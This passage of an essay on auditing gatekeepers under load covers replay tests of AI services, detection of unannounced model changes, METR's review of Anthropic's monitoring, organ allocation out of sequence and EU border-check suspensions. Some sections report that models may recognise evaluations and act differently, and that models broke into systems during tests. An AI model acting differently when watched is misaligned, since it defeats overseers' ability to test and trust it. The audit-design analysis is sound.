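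An airport can study the effect of load by randomly assigning different planted images to quiet and busy periods and comparing the detection rates. Because this doesn't give pairs of verdicts on the same image, the airport would need nearly 700 images at each load to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 90% to 85%.

People who search in a hurry generally miss more, but the number of misses alone doesn't show why. A hurried screener may need stronger evidence before stopping a bag, or may have become worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. The airport can distinguish the two by also counting how often screeners stop harmless bags. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed for this kind of problem, measures the ability to tell them apart as

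*d*′ = *z*(share of threats detected) − *z*(share of harmless bags stopped),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

| | Threats detected | Harmless bags stopped | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| Busy period, higher threshold | 80% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Busy period, poorer judgement | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

Detection falls to 80% in both busy periods. In the first, screeners distinguish the bags as well as before but are more lenient. In the second, they make more mistakes of both kinds. Telling them to be stricter would fix the first problem, but the second requires more time or staff.

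An AI company can likewise plant cases with known answers in the queue of the people who review its monitor's alerts. The reviewers may do better during the test than they normally do, because people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and planting bad cases makes them more common in the queue. The company also has to remove the planted cases before anyone suspends an account or calls the police.

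### The same physics question for three months

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, ran something close to a replay test of a commercial AI service. They sent one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours, from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The question had four statements about batteries and bulbs, and each answer could score between 0 and 1. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63, with no overall rise or fall.

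The researchers attributed about 20% of the variation in the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly cycles, which together could move the average by as much as 0.14. They suggested that the provider might use methods that need less computation when its servers are busy, but said that their data did not establish the cause.

Their published figures give reason to doubt even the cycles. The scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten answers should have a standard deviation of about 0.082 by chance alone. The reported spectrum implies a standard deviation of about 0.083 for the averages, which leaves little room for a real cycle of the size they describe. They also tested nearly 90 possible cycle lengths, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, so about four of the six cycles they found could have arisen by chance.

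The design is still worth copying, because it held the version, settings and question fixed and ran for many weeks. An auditor could improve it by asking hundreds of questions near the limit of the model's ability and collecting more answers at each time. The auditor should also record the load, since the time of day is a poor measure of it when a service has users and data centres around the world. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend running the same test on a privately hosted model. If load causes the cycle, a model with no other users should not show one.

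### What outsiders can detect

Customers can't see how busy an AI service is, but they can sometimes tell that the service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers sent each service the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little from request to request, so the researchers compared averages. In tests on small open models with known modifications, the method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Checking one service hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

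For more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 connections to models from 10 providers and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. They had no independent record of the providers' changes, so they counted only very large jumps. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it made changes regularly. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI, which supplied 19 of the connections.

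This is good evidence that services change without notice, but it provides little information about load. The method compares one 24-hour period with the next. If a provider used a smaller model every afternoon, both periods would include an afternoon and the averages would match. An auditor could look for load effects in the same measurements by comparing busy hours with quiet ones. Even then, the letter "x" tests only the model, so the auditor would not detect that a separate safety filter had timed out or raised its threshold.

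Many services do not reveal token probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the words a model returns. The method first searches for inputs on which the model's output varies between two answers, then checks whether the proportion of each answer changes. Filling a replay set with borderline cases applies the same principle. The paper tests the method on 131 connections to 78 models.

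Full benchmarks are easier to interpret but less sensitive. *GardenBench* (2026), a small set of tests that researchers run every day, recorded a slight dip in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between July 26 and 27. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but one small dip in a nine-day trial could easily be chance.

### When test traffic gets different treatment

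A replay test measures only how the gatekeeper treats the test cases. If the operator sends them from an internal account, they may go to a less busy group of servers or get priority over customers' requests. The test would then show a steady standard even if the standard applied to customers changed with load. The operator can check for this by comparing the server records and response times of test cases with those of ordinary requests sent at the same time. If customers wait three times as long at the busiest hour and the test cases don't, the test cases aren't under the same load.

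A provider might also recognise an outside tester's queries and treat them differently. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could give consistent answers only to monitoring queries, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the same model, while avoiding query patterns that would identify a test. Their method works only for models that the auditor can run independently.

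A language model may also recognise a test without being told. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes. In a replay test, this would probably hide a shift rather than create one. A model that suspects a test and refuses every doubtful request will refuse them at both loads, even if it becomes more lenient towards real users. This is a good reason to build the set from real past requests, with private details replaced, rather than artificial ones. The operator should also retire cases after a while, in case they have entered a model's training data.

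### What outside auditors are allowed to see

Only the operator knows the load, the thresholds and which checks failed to run, so an outside auditor depends on the operator's cooperation. Recent work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how much the terms of access can vary.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Part of that argument rests on monitors that check how staff use the models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They thought the company was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples missing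 from the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers could judge what Anthropic had written about its monitors, including some evidence the public could not see, but they could not test the monitors to confirm how well they worked. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. The review does not cover load, so it provides no evidence on whether the monitors become stricter or more lenient when busy.

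Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's next assessment covered a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted evidence. Wider access can therefore give an auditor better grounds for a conclusion without letting anyone else check it.

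Preparing records for an outsider can be useful in itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

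Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or disprove. A replay test could supply a narrow claim of this kind. For example, a company might state that at twice its normal load, the share of a fixed set of cases that its monitor flags falls by no more than half a percentage point. To verify this, an auditor would need to choose some of the cases and the times of the runs, see the load records, and have permission to publish how many cases changed from flagged to unflagged and how many changed the other way. None of this would require the company to reveal the cases or how its model works.

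## Auditing recorded exceptions: organs allocated out of sequence

Most gatekeepers keep no record of departures from their own standard, so auditors have to look for them with samples, comparisons and replay tests. In the American organ transplant system, staff who skip a patient on the list for an organ are supposed to record it by entering a code against that patient's name. Researchers have used these codes to work out how often staff skip people, for which organs, and who benefits.

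### The match run and the bypass codes

When a donor dies, a computer ranks the compatible patients for each organ in a list called the *match run*. For kidneys, the rank depends mainly on waiting time, with extra priority for children, for people whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, and for people near the donor. One of 55 regional *organ procurement organisations* (slightly more in earlier years) then offers the organ to the patients' hospitals in list order, and each hospital accepts or declines on its patient's behalf. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the ranking rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

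The stated standard is to offer each kidney in the order of the list, but time is limited. A kidney begins to deteriorate when surgeons cut off its blood supply, and every refusal uses up some of the hours that remain. A coordinator who doubts that the next hospitals on the list will accept in time can turn to *allocation out of sequence*, skipping them and calling a hospital known for taking difficult organs. That hospital may then give the kidney to any of its patients, whatever their rank.

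The coordinator enters a *bypass code* for each patient skipped. A review by OPTN (2025) listed five codes that can mark an organ as out of sequence and described faults in most of them.

| Code | Meaning | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 861 | Transport problems, such as distance or weather | The explanation is free text, which is hard to analyse |
| 862 | The organ needs urgent placement | Same as 861 |
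| 863 | The coordinator is trying to place the organ quickly | Staff sometimes use it where 861 or 862 fits better |
| 887 | Same as 863, but software enters it | None listed, though coordinators cannot enter it themselves |
| 799 | Any other reason | Staff use it inconsistently |

The codes are much better at showing that someone was skipped than at showing why. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) counted about 15 million skipped kidney offers between 2020 and 2024. Code 863, which indicates that the coordinator was in a hurry, accounted for 91% of them. Nearly every exception is made in a hurry, so the code does little to help an auditor understand a particular one.

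### From rescue measure to routine

Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that procurement organisations skipped patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share a few years earlier. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, reports a steeper rise, from about 1% in 2019 to 18% in 2024. The two counts probably define exceptions differently, but the share clearly rose. Yu and colleagues found that out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of all kidney transplants from deceased donors that year.

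Coordinators also began skipping people much sooner. Yu and colleagues looked at donors whose first kidney went to a patient in the proper order and whose second did not. The coordinator typically reached position 393 on the list before leaving the sequence in 2020, but only position 28 in 2024. For all out-of-sequence kidneys, the median position fell from 466 to 29.

By position 393 in the sequence, a coordinator has strong evidence that a kidney is hard to place, but at position 28 she is mostly predicting that it will be. A common definition counts a kidney as hard to place only after position 100, and at least three-quarters of the second kidneys in 2024 had left the sequence before then. Out-of-sequence allocation had also spread from 15 organisations to all 56. Based on these figures, it was more a routine way of placing kidneys than a last resort.

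List position exaggerates the change, however, because one hospital may have dozens of patients in a row and decline for all of them at once. The number of hospitals a coordinator typically tried before leaving the sequence fell by less than a third, from 14 in 2020 to 10 in 2024. The largest drop in position, from 393 to 66, came in 2021, when the number of hospitals fell only from 14 to 13. In March of that year the network began giving priority to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, replacing a system based on local areas. This probably mixed patients from more hospitals near the top of each list. An auditor should therefore count independent refusals as well as positions.

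Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, found that the out-of-sequence share for livers also rose, from 5% to 18%, and that coordinators left the list progressively earlier. The share differed widely between procurement organisations. A conference study described in ConsultantLive's *Allocation Out of Sequence in Liver Transplantation Introduces Systematic Disparities in Access* found that it was 3.5% in one and 40.2% in another. Fifteen of the 57 organisations made half of all the exceptions.

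### Time pressure and difficult organs

The usual defence of an exception is that the organ was hard to place and time was short. There is good evidence that time became shorter. OPTN's *Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation* reports that after the 2021 rule change, the median distance between donor and transplant hospitals rose from 71 to 120 nautical miles, and kidneys' median time in cold storage rose from 17.2 to 19.5 hours. The work of making offers had been growing since before the rule change. According to HealthDay's *Kidney transplant rate increasing but efficiency of allocation system low*, match runs generated 7.9 million kidney offers in 2015 and 29.3 million in 2022.

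The kidneys that coordinators allocated out of sequence were also harder to place on average. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, trained a model to predict whether a donor's kidneys would go unused, based on the donor's medical details and the refusals received by the time surgeons cut off the blood supply. Its average score was 0.22 for donors whose kidneys all went in sequence, 0.40 for those with a kidney that went out of sequence, and 0.72 for those whose kidneys nobody used. The scores work better as a ranking than as probabilities, because they average about 36% across the test donors, but only 23% of those donors had kidneys that went unused.

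The paired kidneys are harder to explain this way. Two kidneys from one donor share that person's age, illnesses and cause of death, yet in 4,313 pairs one was allocated in sequence, typically at position 9, and the other out of sequence. Yu and colleagues conclude that neither organ quality nor timing seems to explain the decision.

The data support a slightly weaker conclusion. The registry doesn't record damage or unusual anatomy in a single kidney, and 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Right kidneys have a shorter vein, which makes them harder to attach, so the characteristics of the individual organ probably had some influence. The second kidney also spent longer in cold storage, 24.1 hours compared with 19.4. This doesn't prove that leaving the sequence wasted time, because the second kidney is by definition the one left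 over, and nobody knows how long it would have taken to place in sequence. But neither the excess of right kidneys nor the longer storage explains a seventeenfold increase in out-of-sequence cases over four years.

Individual hospitals can't settle the matter from their own records. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation Since Implementation of Kidney* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 transplants in Wisconsin, 89 of them out of sequence. Both groups of kidneys had nearly the same average quality score, but the out-of-sequence kidneys came from donors with somewhat poorer kidney function and had spent 2.5 hours longer in storage. The researchers had no standardised information on why any of the 89 were allocated out of sequence.

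### Targets, convenience and favouritism

Federal rules issued in 2020 hold procurement organisations accountable for how many of the organs they recover are transplanted. A coordinator who skips 400 people and places the kidney helps the organisation meet that target, and the number of people skipped is not part of the target. King and Husain (2022), in *Deceased donor kidneys allocated out of sequence by organ procurement organizations*, warned early that pressure to use more organs could increase the practice. In a plan sent to HRSA, OPTN (2025) complained of competing demands, because another federal agency was encouraging organisations to pursue more complex donors than the allocation system was equipped to handle.

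The timing is consistent with the new targets having an effect, but kidney allocation also changed in 2021, only months after the targets were introduced, so we can't separate their effects by dates alone. A national target also doesn't explain by itself why one organisation skips people ten times as often as another. An auditor could test the target's influence by checking whether organisations close to failing it make more exceptions than those comfortably above it. The pressure may be growing, since Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a Florida judge has allowed a new federal rule meant to remove organisations that perform poorly.

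The New York Times, as summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, attributed part of the rise to clinicians putting favouritism and ease ahead of fairness. If ease were the main motive, coordinators might offer a second kidney to the hospital that had just accepted the first, yet only 15% of second kidneys went there in 2024. The first hospital may not have wanted to take the same risk twice, but over the five years the kidneys that went elsewhere travelled nearly twice as far.

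Favouritism should concentrate organs in a few hospitals. In the liver study that ConsultantLive describes, 11 hospitals accounted for more than half of the gains from skipped offers. But seven of the 11 were also among the hospitals that lost most often. A large hospital has patients on most lists, so it will both gain and lose more than a small one.

Hospitals that accept many organs will receive more exceptions if coordinators call whoever is most likely to say yes. Henson and colleagues found this association for livers, and King and Husain found it for kidneys. To detect favouritism, an auditor should therefore compare hospitals with similar acceptance rates and distances from the donor. If two such hospitals each receive 5% of an organisation's ordinary kidneys, but one receives 20% of its exceptions and the other 2%, the organisation needs to explain the difference.

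Whatever the motive, the exceptions changed who received a kidney. Among recipients who had been on dialysis, those given the out-of-sequence kidney in Yu and colleagues' pairs had typically spent 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for those given the other kidney. Recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys were also more likely to have private insurance (29% against 23%) and less likely to be Black (32% against 40%). A hospital in a hurry may choose patients who are easy to reach and ready for surgery, which could produce these gaps unintentionally.

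Difficult organs and shorter deadlines probably explain part of the growth in out-of-sequence allocation, and the targets gave every organisation a reason to do it more often. These factors leave much of the variation between organisations unexplained. Some of that variation will reflect different donors, and the rest looks more like local habit than a shared standard for emergencies.

### Whether hospitals accept less when they are busy

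Hospitals that receive organ offers are gatekeepers too, and their workload could change their standards. A team with one surgeon free on a Sunday night might decline a kidney it would have accepted on a Tuesday morning. The effect on patients could be large because most depend on many such decisions. HealthDay reports that candidates who died on the kidney waiting list had received a median of 25 offers.

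Organ offers are unusually well suited to studying this question because the same kidney is often offered to several hospitals within hours. An auditor can compare the responses of hospitals that had just done several transplants with those of hospitals that had not. Because some hospitals are more selective than others, the auditor should also compare each hospital's busy days with its own quiet days, and adjust for how long the kidney had been in storage. If hospitals then accept 10% of offers on quiet days and 8% on busy ones, load has cut acceptance by a fifth. The same method can be used to compare weekends with weekdays.

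An audit requires the exact time of each offer and answer. The reasons that hospitals record are a poor substitute, because a team that is short of surgeons can find something wrong with most donors. By 2024, the most common reason recorded for refusing the second kidney in Yu and colleagues' pairs was "other", and many hospitals blamed the donor even though another hospital had taken that donor's first kidney.

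Refusals from busy hospitals may also lead to more exceptions. Guan and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of an unused kidney was the number of hospitals that had declined it for more than five patients at once. They took such refusals as a sign of a problem with the organ, but a hospital with no free operating theatre might also refuse this way. A coordinator who mistakes several of these refusals for evidence of a problem with the kidney could skip hundreds of patients whose hospitals had room.

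Hospitals can also make exceptions. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates With Lower* explains that in some areas one hospital's patients fill the top of the list. The hospital can then decline a kidney for the first few and accept it for someone further down. No bypass code appears because each skipped patient technically received an offer.

### The federal audit

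In February 2025 the US Health Secretary directed the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) to audit its use of "other" codes, tighten its rules and propose a way for the public to see how often patients were skipped. OPTN's plan in reply showed that its log was a weak basis for this work. Organisations have 30 days to complete their records, so the system holds no reliable times for decisions made around the donor's surgery. Code 799 also does not always mean an exception, because if the computer produces a second list for the same organ, staff may use 799 for patients who refused it the first time. OPTN expected new codes and training to take 14 to 19 months.

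Code 799 was still worth auditing. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* searched the text that staff had typed beside "other" codes and found 122 out-of-sequence transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023. The 430 made up 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants that year, and five organisations were responsible for 66% of the transplants coded this way. An auditor who counted only codes 861 to 863 would have missed these transplants and made those five organisations look far more compliant than they were.

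In May HRSA asked for an *analytical definition*, meaning a rule precise enough to count exceptions from the data. The network first changed its general definition, which had covered organs "offered, accepted, and transplanted" outside the list order. It replaced "and" with "or" so that failed attempts would count. If coordinators try to place 100 kidneys out of sequence and succeed with 70, a log of transplants contains only the 70 successes, so nobody can tell from it how often the method works. Guan and colleagues had this problem because the data did not show whether anyone had tried to place the unused kidneys out of sequence.

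The network chose to count an allocation as out of sequence if any of the five codes is present. This rule is simple to apply, but it depends on someone entering a code. Yu and colleagues describe a practice in which an organisation makes an open offer to many hospitals and has them enter refusals, which leaves no bypass code. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records a concern that a coordinator could also make an out-of-sequence offer by telephone without the system capturing it.

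The network and the health department disagreed about whether all these exceptions broke the rules. A federal regulation lets a transplant programme give an organ to any suitable patient if it would otherwise go unused, and the network cited this as proof that some exceptions were legitimate. The health department replied, as quoted in OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, that the regulation gives this power to hospitals, not procurement organisations. HRSA's *Staying Compliant* adds that no organisation is currently approved to use a special fast-track procedure. Counting codes can't resolve this disagreement, so an auditor should report the number of exceptions separately from the number judged improper.

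The department opened a public dashboard in August 2025, which put the out-of-sequence share for June at 15.2%. HRSA's *HHS Expands Oversight of Organ Transplant System with New Surveillance Tool* describes the entries as "potential" out-of-sequence events and says that users can view them by organisation and period. HRSA also began sending the network a monthly report on each procurement organisation, which it keeps private to protect patients. *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* shows that these reports compare the organisation with the national median, show how many hospitals it tried before leaving the list, and give each hospital's share of the exceptions alongside its share of all organs. This is close to what an auditor would need to test for favouritism, but the reports leave out organs that nobody accepted.

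An April board summary from OPTN (2026) reported that exceptions had fallen since 2025 and suggested that closer oversight had changed behaviour. But when regulators count exception codes, an organisation can improve its figures either by making fewer exceptions or by recording fewer of the ones it makes. Auditors could check better by listing everyone ranked above the recipient, regardless of the codes, and looking for a timed record of an offer to each of them.

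The network has moved towards making this possible. In January 2026 OPTN (2026) discussed a draft rule requiring valid offers to be electronic, time-stamped and tied to a particular patient. It also discussed a standard fast track for difficult kidneys, in which several hospitals could consider an offer at once but the highest-ranked patient among those accepting would still get the organ. By April the working group had developed the definition of an offer and criteria for the fast track, while other parts were on hold or awaiting new software. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the health department still lacked detailed plans for fixing known weaknesses in allocation. Some patient groups doubt that every organ needs the same remedy. In a joint letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and others argue that for lungs the problem "has largely resolved itself".

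### Whether keeping to the list wastes organs

Many surgeons defend exceptions by arguing that following the sequence strictly can take so long that the organ becomes unusable and nobody on the list benefits. *Fixing a Mismatch* describes hours lost while the offer of an older kidney passes down the list to distant hospitals, which then decline it.

The strength of this argument depends on how many of the kidneys would otherwise have gone unused, which the log doesn't record. Suppose coordinators skip the list for 1,000 kidneys. If 400 would otherwise have gone unused, the practice saves those 400 and moves the other 600 to lower-ranked patients. If only 20 would have gone unused, it saves 20 and moves 980. In both studies that followed recipients of these kidneys, they did about as well as other recipients, so the exceptions don't seem to have harmed them, but this result doesn't show how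 many kidneys the exceptions saved.

HRSA replies that non-use rose along with exceptions, and that organisations with more exceptions also waste more organs. Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) reports the same pattern between 2020 and 2023. This is weak evidence, because an organisation that recovers more hard-to-place kidneys would have more exceptions and more unused organs even if every exception were justified. Henson and colleagues found that organisations making more liver exceptions did not get more organs from each donor. This finding is somewhat more useful because it directly tests the promised benefit, but it also compares organisations that may differ in other ways.

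The recent fall in exceptions provides another test, because kidney use should have dropped if exceptions had been saving many kidneys. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared two successive years. The table shows the share of transplanted kidneys allocated out of sequence, grouped by a score that is higher for kidneys with a shorter expected life.

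| Kidney score | November 2023 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| 21–34 | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 35–85 | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| 86–100 | 29.6% | 30.7% |
| All | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Over the same period, the share of recovered kidneys that were transplanted rose from 69.7% to 72.0%. Exceptions became rarer for the better kidneys and held steady for the worst ones, which is consistent with coordinators giving up the exceptions they needed least.

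The comparison has several weaknesses. The network changed how it calculates the score at the start of the second year, so the rows do not contain quite the same kinds of kidney. Organisations also recovered 4% fewer kidneys while the whole system was under investigation, as Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026) describes. They may have stopped recovering the most doubtful kidneys, which would have raised the share used even if placement had not improved. The number of transplants is harder to distort in this way, and it fell by 0.7%. He and colleagues, one of whom sits on the network's board, warn that other changes in regulation may have affected the results. The data are good evidence that exceptions could fall by a sixth without a large loss of transplants, but they don't show that exceptions could fall to zero.

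A fast track with a written threshold would allow a much better test, because an auditor could compare kidneys that barely qualified with kidneys that barely missed. The choice of threshold matters. Guan and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to speed up offers using the quality score alone did not increase the number of kidneys used. Their model ranked an unused donor above a used one 90% of the time when given data on early refusals but no biopsy, and 88% of the time when given a biopsy but no refusals. A trigger based on refusals could therefore work sooner, provided someone checks that hospitals are refusing because of the kidney and not because they are busy.

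### What a usable exception log needs

Any operator that lets staff or software depart from a rule can learn from these faults. A bank might let some payments skip review on a busy day, or an AI company might let a trusted customer's requests bypass a slow safety check. In either case, the log should let an auditor reconstruct each decision without relying on the memory or good faith of the person who made it.

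| What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The time of the decision, stamped by the system | Match each exception to the load at that moment |
| The trigger as a number, such as hours left or refusals so far | Check whether the trigger has moved over the months |
| One specific reason from a short list, with free text only as an addition | Compare reasons between teams |
| Everyone passed over, and who gained | Test for favouritism and uneven effects |
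| The person or program that made the exception | Find teams that make far more than others |
| The result, including failed attempts | Estimate how often the exception achieved its purpose |
| Similar cases that stayed within the rule | Estimate what would have happened without it |

Operators tend to leave out the last row because a case that follows the rule doesn't seem to belong in an exception log. Without that row, the bank could learn that 2% of the payments it let through were fraudulent, but not whether the fraud rate was higher among the payments it held.

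The "other" category needs its own limit. If staff choose it for more than a few percent of exceptions, the list probably lacks a reason they often need, or they have found that nobody checks those entries. Reading 50 of them would usually show which.

An auditor should also test whether the log is complete, using records that the people making exceptions do not control. On the imaginary bank's busy day, 400 payments score above 0.80. Suppose reviewers must open all of them unless someone logs an exception. If the bank has 200 review files and 170 logged exceptions, 30 payments passed with no explanation. The auditor should investigate those 30 first. If the number grows after managers start watching the exception rate, staff have probably stopped logging exceptions they still make.

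## Writing overload rules that are visible and expire

An operator that finds silent drift can add capacity and bring the applied standard back to the stated one. If it can't do that in time, it can write down how far the standard may move and under what conditions, which turns the drift into a declared relaxation. The benchmark sets how far each criterion may be relaxed, and the overload rule must specify who can start the relaxation, who is told about it and what ends it.

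A complete rule has seven parts. A passport hall might fill them in like this.

| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The wait passes 45 minutes | Any busy hour can count as an emergency |
| Checks to drop and checks to keep | Officers may skip fingerprints but never the police watchlist | Staff drop whatever takes longest |
| Authority | The duty inspector approves each use | Nobody answers for the decision |
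| Record | Start, end, length of the queue and reason | Nobody can count the uses |
| Notice | A sign in the hall and a published monthly total | Travellers and auditors assume that every check ran |
| End | Two hours for each use, and six months for the rule itself | The emergency becomes the normal way of working |
| Later review | Officers take fingerprints from a sample of the same travellers when they leave | Nobody learns what the relaxation let through |

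### Europe's six-hour rule

The Entry/Exit System (EES), which started on October 12, 2025, is the European Union's database of short-stay visitors from outside the EU. It replaces passport stamps with a digital record of each crossing, including fingerprints and a facial image.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) phased the system in and let countries suspend it to relieve long queues. For the first 180 days, a country could suspend the system at a crossing point fully, recording nothing, or partly, recording everything except biometrics. For the next 90 days, it could suspend the system only partly, for at most six hours, and only when exceptional traffic made the wait "excessive". The country had to tell the European Commission and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the database, why it had suspended the system and for how long.

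This rule rightly names the one check that officers may drop, limits each use and has an end date. The regulation also deals with the gaps that a relaxation leaves in the data. During the first 180 days, authorities had to ignore the system's automatic list of overstayers and could not act against someone solely because the database had no record of a crossing. Frontex, the EU's border agency, could not use the data for risk analysis. An AI company should likewise mark the records it makes under a relaxation, so that nobody later trains a classifier on them or uses them to set a threshold.

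The trigger is much weaker because the regulation doesn't define how long a wait must be to count as excessive. One airport could suspend the checks after 30 minutes and another after three hours, and both could claim to have followed the rule. The regulation doesn't specify what rank of officer must approve a suspension. It sets no minimum gap between suspensions, so an auditor would have to look for six-hour periods in close succession. Countries had up to six hours to give notice, so it could arrive after the suspension had ended. The regulation doesn't require anyone to review the travellers who passed without giving biometrics.

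Each suspension during the first 180 days also made an extension of the period more likely, because the 90 days grew by 60 if fewer than 80% of the files made in those 180 days contained biometrics. *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (Corry, 2026) describes a grace period of 150 days, which implies that the share was below 80%. Part of the shortfall was intended, since countries could leave biometrics out altogether for the first 60 days. An operator that wants its relaxation to end should make any extension depend on progress in adding capacity.

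French officers at Dover check passports before travellers cross the Channel. Rowland (2026) reported in *France-UK travel* on July 31 that biometric checks on car passengers there were still suspended and that the registration kiosks were not expected to work before September. France said it wanted to keep traffic flowing, which is a reasonable aim, but a suspension lasting all summer is hard to reconcile with a rule that allows six hours in exceptional circumstances.

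### What happened when the rule expired

Airports and airlines asked for the whole system to stop until it worked better. The EU refused in July 2026, although it acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots" (Corry, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*, 2026). In August, border authorities said that the number of travellers was forcing them to switch the system off (Macdonald, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, 2026). Nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, asked for more time. Frontex said the power to suspend biometric checks would not be renewed (Corry, *No more opt-outs for airport queues*, 2026), and it expired on September 6.

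There is a good case for that decision. A database with many missing fingerprints is less useful for catching people who return under another name. Most crossings also seemed to cope. Early reports on September 6 put the average wait at 13 minutes, according to Corry's *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY* (2026). If only 20 places have trouble, suspending checks everywhere is a poor remedy.

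The airports' case rests on the worst hours. On the same day, travellers queued for two and a half hours in Prague. Corry (2026), in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire*, gives the likely cause, a rise in processing time from 20 to 90 seconds per passenger. Ten booths can handle 1,800 people an hour at 20 seconds each, but only 400 at 90 seconds. Suppose 600 people arrive each hour for three hours. At the old processing time, the ten booths would be idle most of the time. At the new one, 600 people are still waiting after three hours, and the last of them waits an hour and a half. Avoiding the queue would take 15 booths. Ryanair blamed broken kiosks and a shortage of staff, and asked for the power to suspend checks to be extended until at least April 2027, according to Corry's *Ryanair calls for EES derogation to be extended* (2026).

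Both positions can be true, because an average of 13 minutes can include waits of more than two hours. A local rule with a measured trigger would have addressed both. For example, a crossing point could drop biometrics when the wait passed 60 minutes, but only if its government had published a plan for more booths.

The formal rule lapsed and an informal one took its place. Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (2026) reported on September 14 that officials had informally allowed countries to delay full checks indefinitely, after insisting there would be no extension. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026) cites technical problems and fears of delays as background. Corry describes the Commission's approach as flexible, with no fixed new date.

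Under the expired rule, an auditor could have compared a border post's suspensions with the six-hour limit and with its notices to the Commission. An informal permission with no published conditions gives the auditor nothing to compare them with. Renewing the old rule for six months, with its limits and notices, would have relieved the queues just as well and left a record. The queues have not gone away, and *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (Cudahy, 2026) reported on December 2 that the industry was still complaining about them.

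If capacity is still short when an overload rule reaches its end date, people will keep the relaxation going by some other means, as Meta did when its pandemic rule for closing appeals outlasted the shortage of reviewers. The operator should therefore decide beforehand what will happen in that case, such as a public renewal by someone more senior or a limit on arrivals.

### British border checks before 2011

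The United Kingdom had a written overload rule for its border but still lost track of what its officers were doing. In November 2011 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, learned that staff had suspended some checks without ministers' approval. The UK Border Agency suspended the head of its Border Force, and May commissioned a report from the chief inspector, John Vine. According to the Home Office's *Home Secretary's statement on border security*, Vine found that checks had been suspended regularly since at least 2007.

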